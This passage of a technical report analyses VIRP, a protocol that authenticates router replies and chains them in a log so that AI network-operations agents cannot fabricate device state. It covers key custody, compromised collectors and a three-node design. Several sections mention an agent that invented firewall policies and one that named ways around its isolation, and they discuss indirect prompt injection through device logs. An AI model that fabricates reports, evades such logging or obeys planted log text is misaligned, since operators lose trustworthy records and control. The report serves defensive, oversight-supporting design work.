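Long replies have caused other problems. A v1 message can hold at most 65,475 bytes of device output, which is plenty for a BGP summary but too little for the full internet routing table, with its roughly one million routes. Before Howard corrected the truncation bug, the collector cut over-long replies before computing the tag, so the remaining fragment carried a valid tag. If R1 had hundreds of neighbours and the cut fell just before the failed one, an agent's report of "no sessions down" would have matched the authenticated record, and checking the report against the log would not have revealed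 the error. Under the corrected rule, the collector must return an authenticated error when it can't deliver the whole reply.

Some replies are short enough to send but too long for the log. The collector authenticates them and gives them to the agent without adding them to the hash chain. Howard doesn't state the size limit. He requires software to label these observations as "authenticated-but-unchained" and not to count them as chain evidence. If somebody later deletes one, the chain still verifies. This gap affects some of the most valuable evidence, since full configurations and routing tables are among the longest things a router prints. It should be one of the easier gaps to close, because the log could store a hash of the reply and keep the text elsewhere. Howard has something like this in mind but hasn't yet defined it.

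### The 35-router run

Howard's sweep of 35 emulated routers, which took under three minutes, shows how the recording performs under load. The May revision describes the test in the most detail. Howard built the network in GNS3, a program that emulates network equipment, and divided the Cisco 7206VXR routers among five autonomous systems (networks under separate management that exchange routes over BGP). The physical devices were a FortiGate 200G firewall and a Cisco 3850 switch. The collector worked on 16 devices at a time, so 35 routers would need three batches.

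Howard also reports that no genuine observation failed verification. Together with the unbroken sequence numbers, this shows that the authentication kept up with 16 simultaneous connections without losing or damaging anything. The speed is harder to judge because Howard doesn't say how many commands each router received. He also doesn't say whether the run used v1 or v2, which matters because genuine observations could arrive out of order over 16 parallel connections and be rejected under v2's strict rule on sequence numbers.

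In the same lab, the agent started from a single address and explored the network for five minutes. It found 12 live hosts, identified their makers and operating systems, and obtained an authenticated observation for each confirmed device.

Neither exercise tested whether VIRP catches false data. The absence of false positives in the May results is therefore weak evidence that it can detect false data, since a system that never raised an alarm would also have none. A proper test would mix altered, relabelled and replayed observations with genuine ones and count how many of each the verifier accepted. The software's test suite does some of this on a small scale, with deliberate replays. Howard has not published a comparable test on a running network, or one in which an agent ignores the collector and writes false device output into its report, as happened with the invented firewall policies.

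## Who holds the keys and what each holder can forge

The tag on entry 5 of the BGP case is good evidence that the router returned "Idle" only if the agent couldn't have computed the tag itself. A valid tag shows that someone with the right key made it, so its value as evidence depends on who has that key.

### Isolating the agent

VIRP requires that the agent hold no observation key. With the key, the agent could write "Established" and compute a matching tag, and every verifier would accept the observation. VIRP also requires that the agent have no direct path to the devices. If it could log in to R1 directly, it could change the router without the collector recording anything, and the log would still verify because its existing entries would be intact. Cryptography can't prevent this, so Howard relies on firewalls and operating-system permissions. He added the isolation requirement after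 the agent he was testing named ways around the boundary.

The isolation has to come from outside the agent's process. In Howard's lab, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) applies firewall rules that the agent's machine can't change, even if an intruder takes full control of it. On that machine, the agent runs under an account with few privileges and can't open credential files. In his HackerNoon essay, Howard contrasts such barriers with instructions in a prompt, which an agent can disregard. The contrast is fair, but a firewall rule works only while it's configured correctly, and the log wouldn't show a lapse, so anyone who relies on the log has to check the isolation separately.

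*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a system with the same dependence. A proxy sits between an agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call. It can record every action only if the agent has no other route, such as a command line or built-in web access, and coding agents often have both. The proxy keeps the signing key in its own process and removes it from the settings it passes to the tools. In 40 test calls, including ten in which the tool crashed midway, no key leaked through those settings.

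Maxwell's proxy and agent can run on one machine. If the key is in a file, any program under the same user account can read it, so Maxwell advises giving the proxy its own account or container when the machine runs untrusted code. Neither would protect the key from an attacker who controls the operating system. VIRP keeps its observation key on a separate host, so full control of the agent's machine doesn't give an attacker the key.

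### VIRP's six kinds of key

The table shows what someone could do with each of VIRP's keys, whether they hold it legitimately or have stolen it.

| Key | Who holds it | What the holder can forge | What the holder can't forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation key (O-Key), for MACs | The collector and every program that checks observations | v1 observations, and v2 observations if the holder has the inputs for the session key | Log entries, requests, approvals |
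| Session key, for MACs | The collector, which derives a new one for each session | v2 observations from that session | Observations from other sessions, v1 observations, log entries |
| Request key (R-Key), for MACs | The agent's side, if the deployment uses this key, and the program that checks requests | Requests | Observations, log entries, approvals |
| Chain key (K_chain), for MACs | The collector and every program that checks the MACs on log entries | Log entries, and therefore the log's whole history | Observations, approvals |
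| Approver key, for signatures | A person who can approve changes | That person's approvals | Observations, log entries, other people's approvals |
| Federation key, for signatures | An organisation that shares records with others | Shared records in that organisation's name | Observations, log entries, approvals |

The request key is an exception to the idea that the agent holds no keys. VIRP allows the agent's side to authenticate its requests with it, although Howard's current software sends them without a MAC. A thief with this key could forge requests from the agent's side, but the classifier would still assess them, and a RED change would still need a signed approval.

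The software also won't authenticate an observation with a request key, or a request with an observation key. This check mainly catches programming mistakes, since a thief could compute an HMAC with other software. Separate keys give stronger protection, because verifiers check observations under the observation key, and a tag made with a stolen request key wouldn't match.

The separation between the observation key and the chain key matters more. Suppose a thief wants entry 5 to read "Established". The thief needs both the observation key, to make a false observation with a valid tag, and the chain key, to rewrite the log entry so that it refers to that observation. This protects only readers who check both the observation and the log entry. It doesn't help if an intruder takes over the collector, because Howard's setup keeps both keys there.

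The v1 tags and v2 session keys both depend on the O-Key, so a program that needs the key only to check old v1 records could also forge v2 observations if it had the handshake data. Howard recommends a dedicated secret for deriving the session keys but hasn't yet introduced one. Maxwell's design carries a similar risk because it derives five signing keys from one master seed, and anyone who obtained the seed could recreate all five.

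### The power to check is the power to forge

An auditor with the key to check entry 5 could also compute a valid tag for "Established". If the network's owner and the auditor later produce different versions of the entry, the tags can't show which is genuine. A judge who obtained the key to check the tags could also forge them.

Howard tells operators to give the O-Key to as few people and programs as possible, and to trust each holder as much as they trust the collector. His term "independent verifier" is a little misleading, because such a verifier holds the O-Key and can forge whatever it checks. The ProVerif analysis doesn't resolve this problem, because its model assumes that the verifier never produces observations.

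The March draft required the agent's side to check tags "using the O-Node's key fingerprint". The fingerprint, which is the SHA-256 hash of the key, identifies which key the collector is using but can't be used to check a MAC. That requires the key itself, which the agent's side was never allowed to have under the same draft.

The optional module for FRR routing software has to share a MAC key with the collector, so the key is stored on the router that the observations describe. An intruder on that router could use the key to authenticate a report of a BGP session change that never happened. The draft doesn't specify whether each router needs its own key. If several routers shared one, an intruder on any of them could forge events for the others.

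Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from a theft but creates a problem for old records. In March, Howard recommended a new key every 90 days and a temporary "verification-only" store for the old one. But any key that can verify a MAC can also create one, so anyone who holds an old key can forge observations and date them to the period when it was in use. If the operator destroys the old key, nobody can check the genuine observations from that period.

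Howard's alternative is a verification service that keeps the key and returns only "accept" or "reject". An auditor using it couldn't forge anything, but would have to trust its results. This could work well within one company, but it is less useful to an outside auditor if the company under audit runs the service.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes NabaOS, another system with this limitation. The software that runs the agent executes each tool call and computes an HMAC over a receipt, using a key that the language model can't access. The paper calls the receipts "cryptographically signed", but in this report's terms they are authenticated, not signed. Whoever controls the software can forge a valid receipt, even though the model can't.

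### What signatures would change

If the collector signed its observations, the auditor could check entry 5 without being able to forge it. If the owner and the auditor produced different versions, both with valid signatures, a judge would know that someone with the collector's private key had signed both. That would count against the party in charge of the collector.

Howard plans to add signatures to observations, but this requires a new message format. If the signature were optional, programs that included it and programs that left it out would reject each other's records. Users would also need a reliable way to get the right public key and to learn when it stops being valid. Otherwise an attacker could give the auditor their own public key and sign false observations with the matching private key.

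Signatures don't help if the signer is dishonest or compromised. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares several schemes for agent receipts by who holds the signing key. In the Agent Passport System, the agent that performed an action signs the receipt. In Agent Receipts, the platform that runs the agent signs. Pipelock, AgentROA and Attested Intelligence use a proxy or gateway that the agent's operator controls. The operator could sign a false receipt in any of these schemes, so the receipts offer little to someone who distrusts the operator. Even with signatures, VIRP would have the same limitation whenever one company ran both the agent and the collector. Figuera's own proposal gives the signing key to the service that receives the agent's call.

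### The signature that did not exist

From March until August 2026, Howard's drafts described VIRP as if it already signed observations. Revision 01 had only MACs, but in revisions 02 through 05 Howard wrote that every observation carried both an HMAC and an Ed25519 signature. According to the May revision, the private key was in the collector's memory, with an encrypted backup on an operator's laptop, and the agent's host had only the public key. In the HackerNoon essay, Howard wrote that mathematics, not policy, prevented the agent's side from signing observations.

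Revision 06 withdraws the claim because the code signs only approvals and shared records. The May revision hinted at this, since the only line in its test table that mentioned Ed25519 was about shared records.

The mistake could have led operators to give others the ability to forge observations. The Python library for checking observations holds the O-Key and can produce v1 observations, but the May revision stated that it held only a public key and "Cannot produce signatures". An operator who believed the revision might have installed the library on the agent's host, where VIRP forbids the O-Key. The revision also promised clients that "The auditor cannot fabricate findings", which is false of any auditor who holds the O-Key.

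Howard says the changes in revision 06 correct the text and don't weaken the protocol. This is accurate, because the code never had the stronger protection. The main defence against the agent also still works, as long as the agent's host holds no observation key. The mathematics alone can't guarantee this, because the operator decides where to put the key.

### When an intruder controls the collector

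An intruder who takes over the collector's host gets the observation key, the session key, the chain key and the device passwords. In the BGP case, the intruder could write "Established" for entry 5 without contacting R1, give it a valid tag and add it to the log. The intruder could also rewrite earlier entries, although an outsider who had kept an old chain head could detect that. The intruder could even log in to R1, reset every BGP session with `clear ip bgp *` and leave no record. Howard acknowledges that VIRP prevents none of this.

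The intruder still can't forge a person's approval, because the approver's private key is on another machine. The intruder also can't use the genuine approval in entry 3 for other actions, because it covers only the reset of one neighbour. The March design gave weaker protection because its approvals carried MACs, so any program that could check an approval could also have forged one.

The missing approval won't stop the command, because R1 accepts instructions from any account with the right password and permissions. It only prevents the intruder from blaming the reset on an approver. Even this protection can fail, because the list of approvers' public keys is stored on the collector's host. An intruder there could add a public key to the list and sign approvals with the matching private key. An investigator would need a copy of the list from elsewhere to notice the addition.

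Approvers can also keep copies of what they signed. A copy proves that an approval existed, even if the intruder has deleted it from the collector. Proving that nobody approved a change is harder, because the investigator would need a complete history of approvals that the intruder couldn't have edited. A log on the collector's disk can't provide that.

In the March text of revision 01, Howard acknowledged that VIRP couldn't detect a compromised collector. He claimed in revisions 02 to 05 that checking the chain would reveal one, but dropped the claim in revision 06. The claim is wrong if the intruder has the chain key and can produce a chain that passes. Revision 01 also listed warning signs, such as observations from a device that is switched off or output that mentions an interface the device doesn't have. These could expose a careless forger, but not one who copied a genuine reply and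 changed only "Idle" to "Established".

The remaining defences are outside VIRP. The router can restrict what the collector's account can do, and a separate monitoring system can watch for changes the collector didn't record. A read-only account would prevent an intruder from resetting anything, but the present collector also needs to make approved changes.

### Three nodes instead of one

Howard's long-term answer is to divide the collector's work among three programs on separate hosts:

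- The observer node has read-only device passwords and the observation key. It queries devices and authenticates their replies.
- The policy node has the rules, the queue of approvals and an Ed25519 signing key, but no device passwords. It decides which changes can go ahead and signs them.
- The executor node has the passwords needed to change devices. It runs any command that the policy node has signed.

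To reset the BGP session, the agent would send its request to the policy node. After a person approved the request, the policy node would sign the command and forward it to the executor, which would check the signature and run the command. The observer would then query R1 and record "Idle", so the program that made the change would no longer be the one that checked the result.

Howard considers what an attacker could do with each combination of nodes. The last column shows the result of applying his rules for the nodes more strictly.

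| Nodes lost | Howard's assessment | What the design appears to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | False observations, but no approvals or changes | The same, though a false observation could persuade people to approve a harmful change |
| Executor | Repeating commands that the policy node had already signed | Any change, using the stored passwords |
| Policy | Signed commands that nobody runs | Any change, because an honest executor runs whatever the policy node signs |
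| Observer and executor | Any change and false observations, but no matching approval | The same |
| Policy and executor | Any change with a signed authorisation, but the observer records the result | The same |
| Observer and policy | False observations and signed commands, but no way to run them | Any change with a signed authorisation, and false observations to hide it |
| All three | Equivalent to losing the present collector | The same |

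Howard's assessment seems too optimistic in three of the seven cases because he assumes that an attacker who controls the executor would still be bound by its signature check. He notes that an attacker who also controls the observer could alter the executor's code and use its passwords directly, but controlling the executor is enough for that.

Under Howard's rules, an honest executor checks only that the policy node signed a command, not whether the command is sensible. An attacker who compromises the policy node could therefore send harmful commands through the normal route, although Howard writes that such commands "remain inert unless delivered to a compromised Executor Node". This makes losing both the observer and policy nodes especially serious, though Howard considers the policy and executor nodes the most dangerous pair to lose.

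A possible remedy is for the executor to check the human approver's signature as well as the policy node's. RED changes would then keep the protection they have in the present design, where the collector can't reach the approver's key.

The three-node design would still be an improvement. Howard's stated goal is that no single compromised node should be able to both fabricate a device's state and act on the fabrication. The design achieves this in the sense that only the observer can forge observations and only the other two nodes can cause changes. An attacker who controlled only the executor could reset R1's sessions, but an uncompromised observer would record the result the next time it checked R1.

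None of this exists yet. Howard proposes separating the observer and executor first, then the policy node, and finally moving all three to separate hosts. In the early stages, the nodes could share one machine, and an intruder with full control of it could take every key. The finished version would also need secure connections between the nodes and separate procedures for replacing each node's keys.

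### Keys in hardware

A hardware security module stores a key and computes with it without releasing it. The approvers' optional hardware tokens do this and connect to VIRP through PKCS#11, a standard interface. The collector's observation and chain keys are in ordinary memory, where an intruder with enough access could copy them.

In May, Howard wrote that hardware would "eliminate" the risk of keeping keys in memory, but in August he wrote only that hardware would reduce that risk. The second wording is safer, because protecting a key from theft doesn't prevent its misuse. An intruder who controlled the collector could send the module a false "Established" reply and get back a valid tag. An approver's token can also be misused this way, because it signs whatever digest the approver's computer sends it.

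Keeping the observation key in a hardware module can still limit how long the intruder forges observations, because the forging would stop once the operator removed the intruder from the collector. An intruder who had copied the key could continue elsewhere. Observations forged before the removal would keep their valid tags, so the operator would have to work out when the intrusion began and distrust everything the collector had authenticated since then.

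## Whether the device's answer is true

If the keys are safe, the collector works as designed, and the tag on entry 5 of the BGP case is valid, the engineer knows that the collector received "Idle" in reply to its query, but not whether the session was really down. Howard acknowledges in revision 06 that authentication doesn't certify a device's true state. It shows only that the collector obtained certain bytes for a recorded request.

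### How an exact record can mislead

An intruder who controls R1 can change what it prints, and the collector will authenticate the false reply like any other. The intruder might hide a BGP session that diverts traffic. They might also make R1 list a healthy session as Idle, so that the agent requests a reset and a person who sees the authenticated observation approves it. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malicious software can take over a device and also keep it from reporting the takeover.

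A router that nobody has attacked can still give an outdated answer. VIRP's collector has to run each command afresh, but the router may build its reply from older data. By default, a Cisco router lists an interface's traffic rates as averages over about five minutes, so a link that stopped carrying traffic a minute ago can still appear busy. Many routers also keep one copy of their routes in software and another in the hardware that forwards packets. If the two copies differ, the router can list a route that its packets don't follow. The timestamp on the observation doesn't reveal either problem, because it comes from the collector.

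The reply can also come from the wrong device. The collector reaches R1 at a network address, and someone may have replaced the router, given two devices the same address, or put a pair of firewalls behind a shared address. The device ID in VIRP's v2 header doesn't rule this out, because the collector fills it in. SSH offers some protection because the device must prove it holds a private key, and the collector can compare the matching public key with a stored copy. This works only if the stored copy is right and the collector refuses to connect when the keys differ. Revision 06 has no rule on either point.

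### Text planted for the agent to read

A device's accurate report can also contain text that an attacker wrote. For example, a firewall's log of failed logins may include the usernames that strangers typed. An engineer would probably ignore an odd username, but a language model may follow an instruction hidden in it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about cloud logs. Outsiders choose many of the strings in these logs, and a cloud provider that records them accurately also passes them to every program that reads the log. The paper warns that fabricated signs of an intrusion could then seem credible to an analyst because the system reporting them has other, well-supported findings. VIRP's tags could make them seem more credible still if people take "verified" to mean that the content is true.

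According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Pasquini and colleagues carried out such attacks in experiments by planting misleading content in the telemetry (logs and measurements) that IT operations agents read. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and evaded three defences, including Prompt-Guard2. Both models are now old, so the rate may differ for current agents.

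*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks of this kind that led agents to compromise the server clusters they managed. A filter that used the known structure of the telemetry blocked the attacks without hurting normal performance. Router output may be harder to filter, because many commands return loosely formatted text. VIRP's collector also has to authenticate each reply unaltered, so a filter would have to work on a copy, and the agent would read something slightly different from what the log contains. An auditor would need the filter's rules to work out what the agent had seen.

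*NetInjectBench* (2026) applies the problem to network operations. Its scenarios put fake approvals, fake emergencies, false claims to speak for a vendor and other misleading text in switch logs, firewall logs, routing alerts and tickets. In scenarios with an approved change, the agent gets credit for making the change only if details such as the device, the patch and the maintenance window match trusted records.

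VIRP would stop some of these attacks. A fake approval in a log wouldn't authorise a high-risk change, because the collector requires an approver's signature on that command for that device. But the benchmark also covers attacks that persuade an agent to dismiss a security warning or reveal sensitive information, and an agent can do both without changing any device. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) treats prompt injection as a central design problem because operations agents depend heavily on tickets, written procedures and chat transcripts. These documents don't pass through VIRP's collector, so its log wouldn't show what an agent had read in a poisoned ticket. If the planted text came from a device instead, the log would preserve it, and an investigator could at least see what had misled the agent.

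### Authenticating inside the router

Howard's module for FRRouting (FRR), a free routing program for Linux and similar systems, moves authentication closer to the source. It runs inside bgpd, FRR's BGP component. FRR calls the module through four hooks, each tied to a kind of event.

| Hook | Event | Tier | Main details recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| peer_status_changed | A session changes state | GREEN, or YELLOW if it leaves Established | The neighbour, the old state and the new state |
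| peer_backward_transition | A session drops out of Established | YELLOW | The neighbour, the last event and how long the session had been up |
| bgp_process | A neighbour announces or withdraws a route | GREEN | The block of addresses and the neighbour |
| bgp_route_update | The router chooses a different best route | GREEN | The old and new routes, with their paths |

The module writes the details as up to 4,096 bytes of JSON and puts a 28-byte header in front. It then computes an HMAC-SHA256 tag over both and sends everything to the collector, which checks the tag and adds the observation to its log. The module only reads events and can't change a route or a session.

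Entry 5 records a single query, so it shows the session's state at only one moment after the reset. If the session returned 20 seconds later, the module would record the change and its time, and the engineer would know when the agent's "now Established" had become true. The router in the example runs Cisco's software, which can't load the module, but its neighbour might run FRR.

The module offers much less protection against false data, because an intruder on the router can authenticate invented events with the MAC key that the router and collector share. Howard writes in *I Embedded Cryptographic Signatures Inside a BGP Daemon* that no external system holds the key, but the essay's instructions have the user create it on the collector and copy it to the router. The identifier in the header comes from the router's BGP settings, so it doesn't prove which physical device sent the event.

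The module sends its observations through a Unix domain socket, which connects only programs on the same machine. A collector on a separate host therefore needs a relay, which revision 06 doesn't describe for the module. Running the collector on the router instead would put the collector's other keys and device passwords within an intruder's reach.

Howard archived results for the module in a Zenodo note called "Cryptographic Observation Attestation Inside a BGP Routing Daemon". Revision 06 cites the note but repeats none of its figures. The essay describes a lab of 35 routers in 13 autonomous systems, whereas the 35-router lab in revision 06 has five. The essay also lists 47 observations, all delivered: 12 changes of session state, two drops from Established, 18 route announcements or withdrawals and 15 changes of best route. These counts appear in the setup instructions and look like sample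 output, so they are weak evidence of how the module performs.

The five checks in the essay's separate test program cover authentication, verification, tampering, sequence number order and tier assignment. The program runs without FRR, so a pass shows that the tagging code works but not that the events are accurate. Neither the essay nor revision 06 reports how the module handles a full internet routing table. A neighbour that sends one could trigger the bgp_process hook once for every route.

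### Why authenticated routes don't reveal a router's state

BGP has two cryptographic protections, RPKI and BGPsec, but they verify the routes that networks announce, not whether a device's answer is true. Höger, Hesselman and colleagues (2025), in *xBGPsec*, explain that BGP was left open to attack because it has no built-in way to verify routing information. RPKI, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure, lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed statement of which network may announce it. A router that receives an announcement can then check that the network at the start of the path has permission. With BGPsec, each network along the path also signs the announcement before passing it on, so the receiver can check the path.

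RPKI and BGPsec protect route announcements, whereas "Idle" is the state of a session. While the session in the BGP case is down, the neighbour can't send R1 any routes over it, so there is nothing to check. A route that passed both checks an hour ago doesn't show that the session is up now. A valid announcement also doesn't show that R1 accepted the route, chose it over others or forwards packets along it. Howard therefore presents VIRP as a complement to RPKI and BGPsec, which is reasonable, although his module authenticates only what bgpd reports about its own state.

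### Signing network data at its source

An IETF working group is developing a more general way to authenticate network data, using digital signatures instead of shared keys. *Applying COSE Signatures for YANG Data Provenance* (Lopez, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes how to add signatures in COSE, a compact format, to data described in YANG, a language for modelling network settings and state. YANG data records the state of a BGP neighbour in a labelled field rather than as a word in a printed table.

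Signing takes three steps:

1. The signer selects the data and leaves out the field that will hold the signature.
2. It converts the data to a canonical form. The draft gives rules for XML, JSON and CBOR, a compact binary format.
3. It signs the result and puts the signature, with an identifier for the key, in the reserved field.

The recipient removes the signature, repeats the conversion and checks the signature against the result using the signer's public key. The signature stays with the data, so the recipient can check it even after the data pass through a database or an untrusted collection system. Later parties can add countersignatures without changing the original. For instance, R1 could sign its list of neighbours and the collector could countersign it on receipt. An auditor could then check both signatures without being able to forge either. VIRP's observations don't allow this.

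The value of the signature depends on who makes it. The draft lets either individual devices or a central controller hold the private keys. A controller is much like VIRP's collector, since it can sign a false reply from R1 without detecting that it is false. If R1 has its own key, an intruder who controls R1 can make it sign "Established". Lopez and colleagues say the signatures do not protect against incorrect or malicious data from a legitimate signer.

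They also exclude replays, which matters for one of their formats. Routers can send updates as notifications, each in an envelope that gives the time, host name and sequence number. The signature covers the contents but not the envelope, so someone could put yesterday's signed "Established" in an envelope with today's date and the signature would still be valid. The recipient could detect this only if the contents had their own timestamp or another mechanism protected the envelope.

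In *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-yang-provenance-04*, written for the IETF's security directorate in April, Roca (2026) judged the draft "not ready". He asked for an explicit threat model and objected to a definition of provenance that included the path the data had taken, because a signature authenticates only the origin. Revision 08, dated 27 October 2026, includes a threat model and a warning that a trail of signatures may have gaps.

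Canonical form has been harder to settle. If two programs convert the same data differently, a genuine signature will fail verification. Slides on the draft for the IETF's July 2026 meeting describe this as "the big elephant in the room", but present the document as ready for Last Call, a final round of comments. The draft is still with the working group, expires on 30 April 2027 and is intended to become a Proposed Standard. It has gone further in the IETF than VIRP, which no working group has adopted. But it applies only to YANG data, so it wouldn't cover the text that R1 prints in reply to "show ip bgp summary".

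### A chip that vouches for the router's software

A signature from R1 is more trustworthy if R1 runs the software its owner expects. Remote attestation checks this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside the device. Fedorkow and colleagues at Juniper, Cisco and the US National Security Agency describe how to do this on routers, switches and firewalls. The IETF published their procedure as RFC 9683 in December 2024, as guidance rather than a standard.

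The manufacturer installs two key pairs in the chip, one to identify the router and the other to sign evidence about its software. The private keys never leave the chip. The manufacturer, or another authority the owner trusts, supplies signed reference values, which are hashes of the software that should be on the router.

When R1 starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before launching it. The firmware hashes the loader, the loader hashes the core of the operating system, and so on. Each hash goes into a log and into one of the chip's registers, which works like a hash chain:

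new register value = H(old register value ‖ hash of the next piece of software)

Software can add to a register but can't set it to a value of its choice. If a modified loader starts, its hash changes the register, and nothing the loader does afterwards can restore the expected value. Once R1 is running, a verifier, such as a network management station, can question it:

1. The verifier opens an encrypted connection. R1 uses its identity key to prove that it is the device with the expected serial number.
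2. The verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce, and asks for certain registers.
3. The chip signs the register values together with the nonce. The signed result is a "quote".
4. R1 returns the quote and the log.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then recomputes the registers from the log. It compares the hashes in the log with the reference values and rejects evidence that took too long to arrive.

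The nonce prevents R1 from reusing an old quote. A compromised router might also try to pass on a quote from a clean one, but the certificates for the two keys contain the same serial number, so the verifier would notice that the quote came from a different device. This also helps when the wrong device is behind an address.

A successful check leaves several things unproved, most importantly what has happened in the router's memory since the software started. Routers often run for months without a restart, and an intruder who exploits a flaw in a running program may change nothing that the chip measured. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running memory to other researchers. They also exclude virtual machines and containers, which many networks now use to run routing software.

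The procedure depends on trusting the code that makes the first measurement. Nothing measures that code, so the manufacturer has to protect it in another way. If a thief moves the chip to a counterfeit router, the counterfeit may pass as genuine. Authentic software may also be unsuitable, so the owner has to decide whether it is the right package.

The quote also isn't linked to any individual reply. The chip signs the register values, but R1's routing software writes "Idle" later, and that text never passes through the chip. A bug in genuine software could therefore produce a false answer on a router that passes every check. A collector could store a recent quote next to entry 5, which would make tampered startup software a less likely explanation for the reply but wouldn't authenticate the reply.

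### Asking the router at the other end

A BGP session has two ends, so the engineer can check R1's answer by querying its neighbour, R2. Entry 2, which shows that R1's interface is up, adds little to this check because it also comes from R1. Suppose the collector queries R2 a few seconds after entry 5, and R2 lists its session with R1 as Active, which means it is trying to connect. The two routers then agree that the session is not established, though they use different words. The agent's report now conflicts with both devices, and a fault or an intruder would have to affect both to produce a false result.

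If R2 lists the session as Established, at least one answer is wrong or out of date. The cause may be harmless. A router that loses contact with its neighbour keeps the session in Established until a timer runs out, which takes three minutes by default on Cisco equipment. The session may also have come back up between the two queries. The engineer should therefore query both routers again after the timer runs out. A contradiction that persists would be good evidence of a fault or tampering, but it wouldn't show which router was responsible. A third source, such as a record of the packets on the link, might show that.

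*HunterAgent* (2026) offers some evidence that separate sources limit the damage from false data. It tested a system that reconstructs intrusions from several kinds of log. A simulated attacker who knew how the system worked added false network traffic records, equal to 5% of a host's daily total. The system's precision (the share of its findings that were correct) fell by 8.7 percentage points, and comparison with the other logs reduced the attack's effect. The test involved computer logs, not routers, and the attacker could add false records to only one source.

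Cross-checks work best for facts that leave a trace elsewhere. R2 can confirm a BGP session with R1 or a route that R1 sent it, but it cannot check whether R1's processor is at 94% load. Two sources can also share a weakness, so R1 and R2 may give the same wrong answer if they run the same faulty software.

VIRP's Baseline Memory makes a different kind of comparison. The collector checks new observations against an authenticated record of the network's known good state. This can reveal that R1 has a new BGP neighbour or a changed interface. It would miss a false reply that matched the baseline, and if R1 was already compromised when the operator created the baseline, the false state would count as normal.

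Revision 06 doesn't require the collector to compare replies from different devices, so someone has to request the second query. If the agent's account is in doubt, the request should come from the engineer or a fixed rule, because the agent could query only the devices that support its report.

If one collector queries both routers, an intruder who controls that collector can forge both replies. If another company owns R2, the engineer may have no access to it, but that company can query R2 with its own collector, sign the record with VIRP's federation key, and share it. The two answers would then come from different devices through different collectors, and neither company could forge the other's signature. The other company would still have to agree to help, and R2's answer would have to arrive soon enough to describe the same moment as entry 5.

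## The append-only log

A valid tag shows that an observation is intact, but not that the log is still complete and in order. If someone deleted entry 2 of the BGP case, the tags on entries 1 and 5 would still match. VIRP's collector therefore also adds observations, requests and outcomes to a hash chain, in which every entry depends on the one before it.

### How VIRP links its entries

A chain entry is separate from the observation it refers to. Entry 5 contains a SHA-256 digest of the observation rather than the word "Idle", and the collector has to keep the observation itself elsewhere. The entry also has a sequence number, a type (observation, intent or outcome), identifiers for the session, the collector and its organisation, and two times. One is the ordinary date and time, and the other comes from a clock that only moves forward, so changing the collector's date doesn't disturb the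 order of the entries.

The link is one more field, which holds the digest of the previous entry. (The first entry has 32 zero bytes there.) In the August revision, Howard has the collector arrange all the fields in one string of bytes, Eᵢ, and compute two values from it:

dᵢ = SHA-256(Eᵢ), where Eᵢ includes dᵢ₋₁

tᵢ = HMAC-SHA256(chain key, Eᵢ)

Anyone can compute the digest dᵢ, which goes into the next entry. Only someone with the chain key can compute the MAC tᵢ.

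### Why the encoding has to be unambiguous

Hash functions work on bytes, so the software must first encode the fields. As with signed YANG data, the same entry must always produce the same bytes. Different entries must also produce different bytes, because otherwise they would share a digest and a MAC, and a forger could substitute one for the other.

Howard's current software is open to such substitutions. It writes entries as JSON and inserts each value directly, so a quotation mark inside a value looks the same as one that ends it. Take a simplified entry with two fields, "id" and "org", and two different sets of values:

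- id is `a` and org is `b","org":"c`
- id is `a","org":"b` and org is `c`

Both produce `{"id":"a","org":"b","org":"c"}`. Because the bytes are identical, the forger doesn't need to break SHA-256. The forger would need some control over a text field, though, and Howard doesn't say whether an agent or an outsider could get it.

Revision 06 replaces the JSON with a fixed binary form. Numbers have a fixed width in bytes, and each piece of text has its length in front of it. In the example, the first id would begin with the length 1 and the second with the length 11, so the two strings would differ. A session identifier must be 16 raw bytes, because the same session could be written as text in two ways. Verifiers must reject any bytes left over after the last field. Apart from two short pieces of text, the encoded fields occupy 141 bytes, whatever the length of the reply.

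As of revision 06, the software's logs still use JSON, so a verifier built only from the new rules would reject them.

### Tampering with the five entries

Suppose an intruder can edit the stored log and the stored observations but has neither the observation key nor the chain key. A verifier with the chain key reads the entries in order. For each one, it recomputes the digest, compares the "previous digest" field with the digest of the entry before, checks that the sequence number has gone up, and recomputes the MAC. The table shows the results.

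| What the intruder does | Digest | Link | Sequence | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points entry 5 to a false "Established" reply | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Does the same and recomputes entry 5's digest | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Deletes entry 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Swaps entries 3 and 4 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

To change entry 5, the intruder has to do more than edit the stored reply, because the edited reply wouldn't match the digest in the entry. The intruder therefore replaces that digest too, then recomputes the digest of the whole entry. No later entry contains the old value, so every link still holds. Only the MAC reveals the change. A plain hash chain gives the newest entry no protection unless someone else has a copy of its hash, and the newest entry is often the one that people are arguing about. (The false reply would also fail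 the separate check of its own tag.)

Deleting entry 2 leaves four genuine entries. Their sequence numbers, 1, 3, 4 and 5, still increase, and VIRP doesn't require them to be consecutive. The link check fails because entry 3 contains the digest of entry 2 but now follows entry 1. If the intruder replaces that digest with entry 1's, entry 3's MAC no longer matches.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate host that decides whether an agent may make each tool call and logs the decision. The log has a stricter rule, under which the verifier reports a gap in the numbering as a separate error from a broken link or a changed row. This makes the cause of a failure easier to find, though VIRP's link check also catches the deletion that leaves the gap.

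Swapping entries 3 and 4 would make the reset appear to come before the request for it. The sequence check fails when 3 follows 4. Three links also fail because entries 4, 3 and 5 each follow the wrong entry. Renumbering the entries would restore the sequence but change their bytes, so their MACs would fail.

All these checks would still pass if the intruder simply removed entry 5, because a chain can't reveal that its end is missing.

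### What "append-only" means in a database

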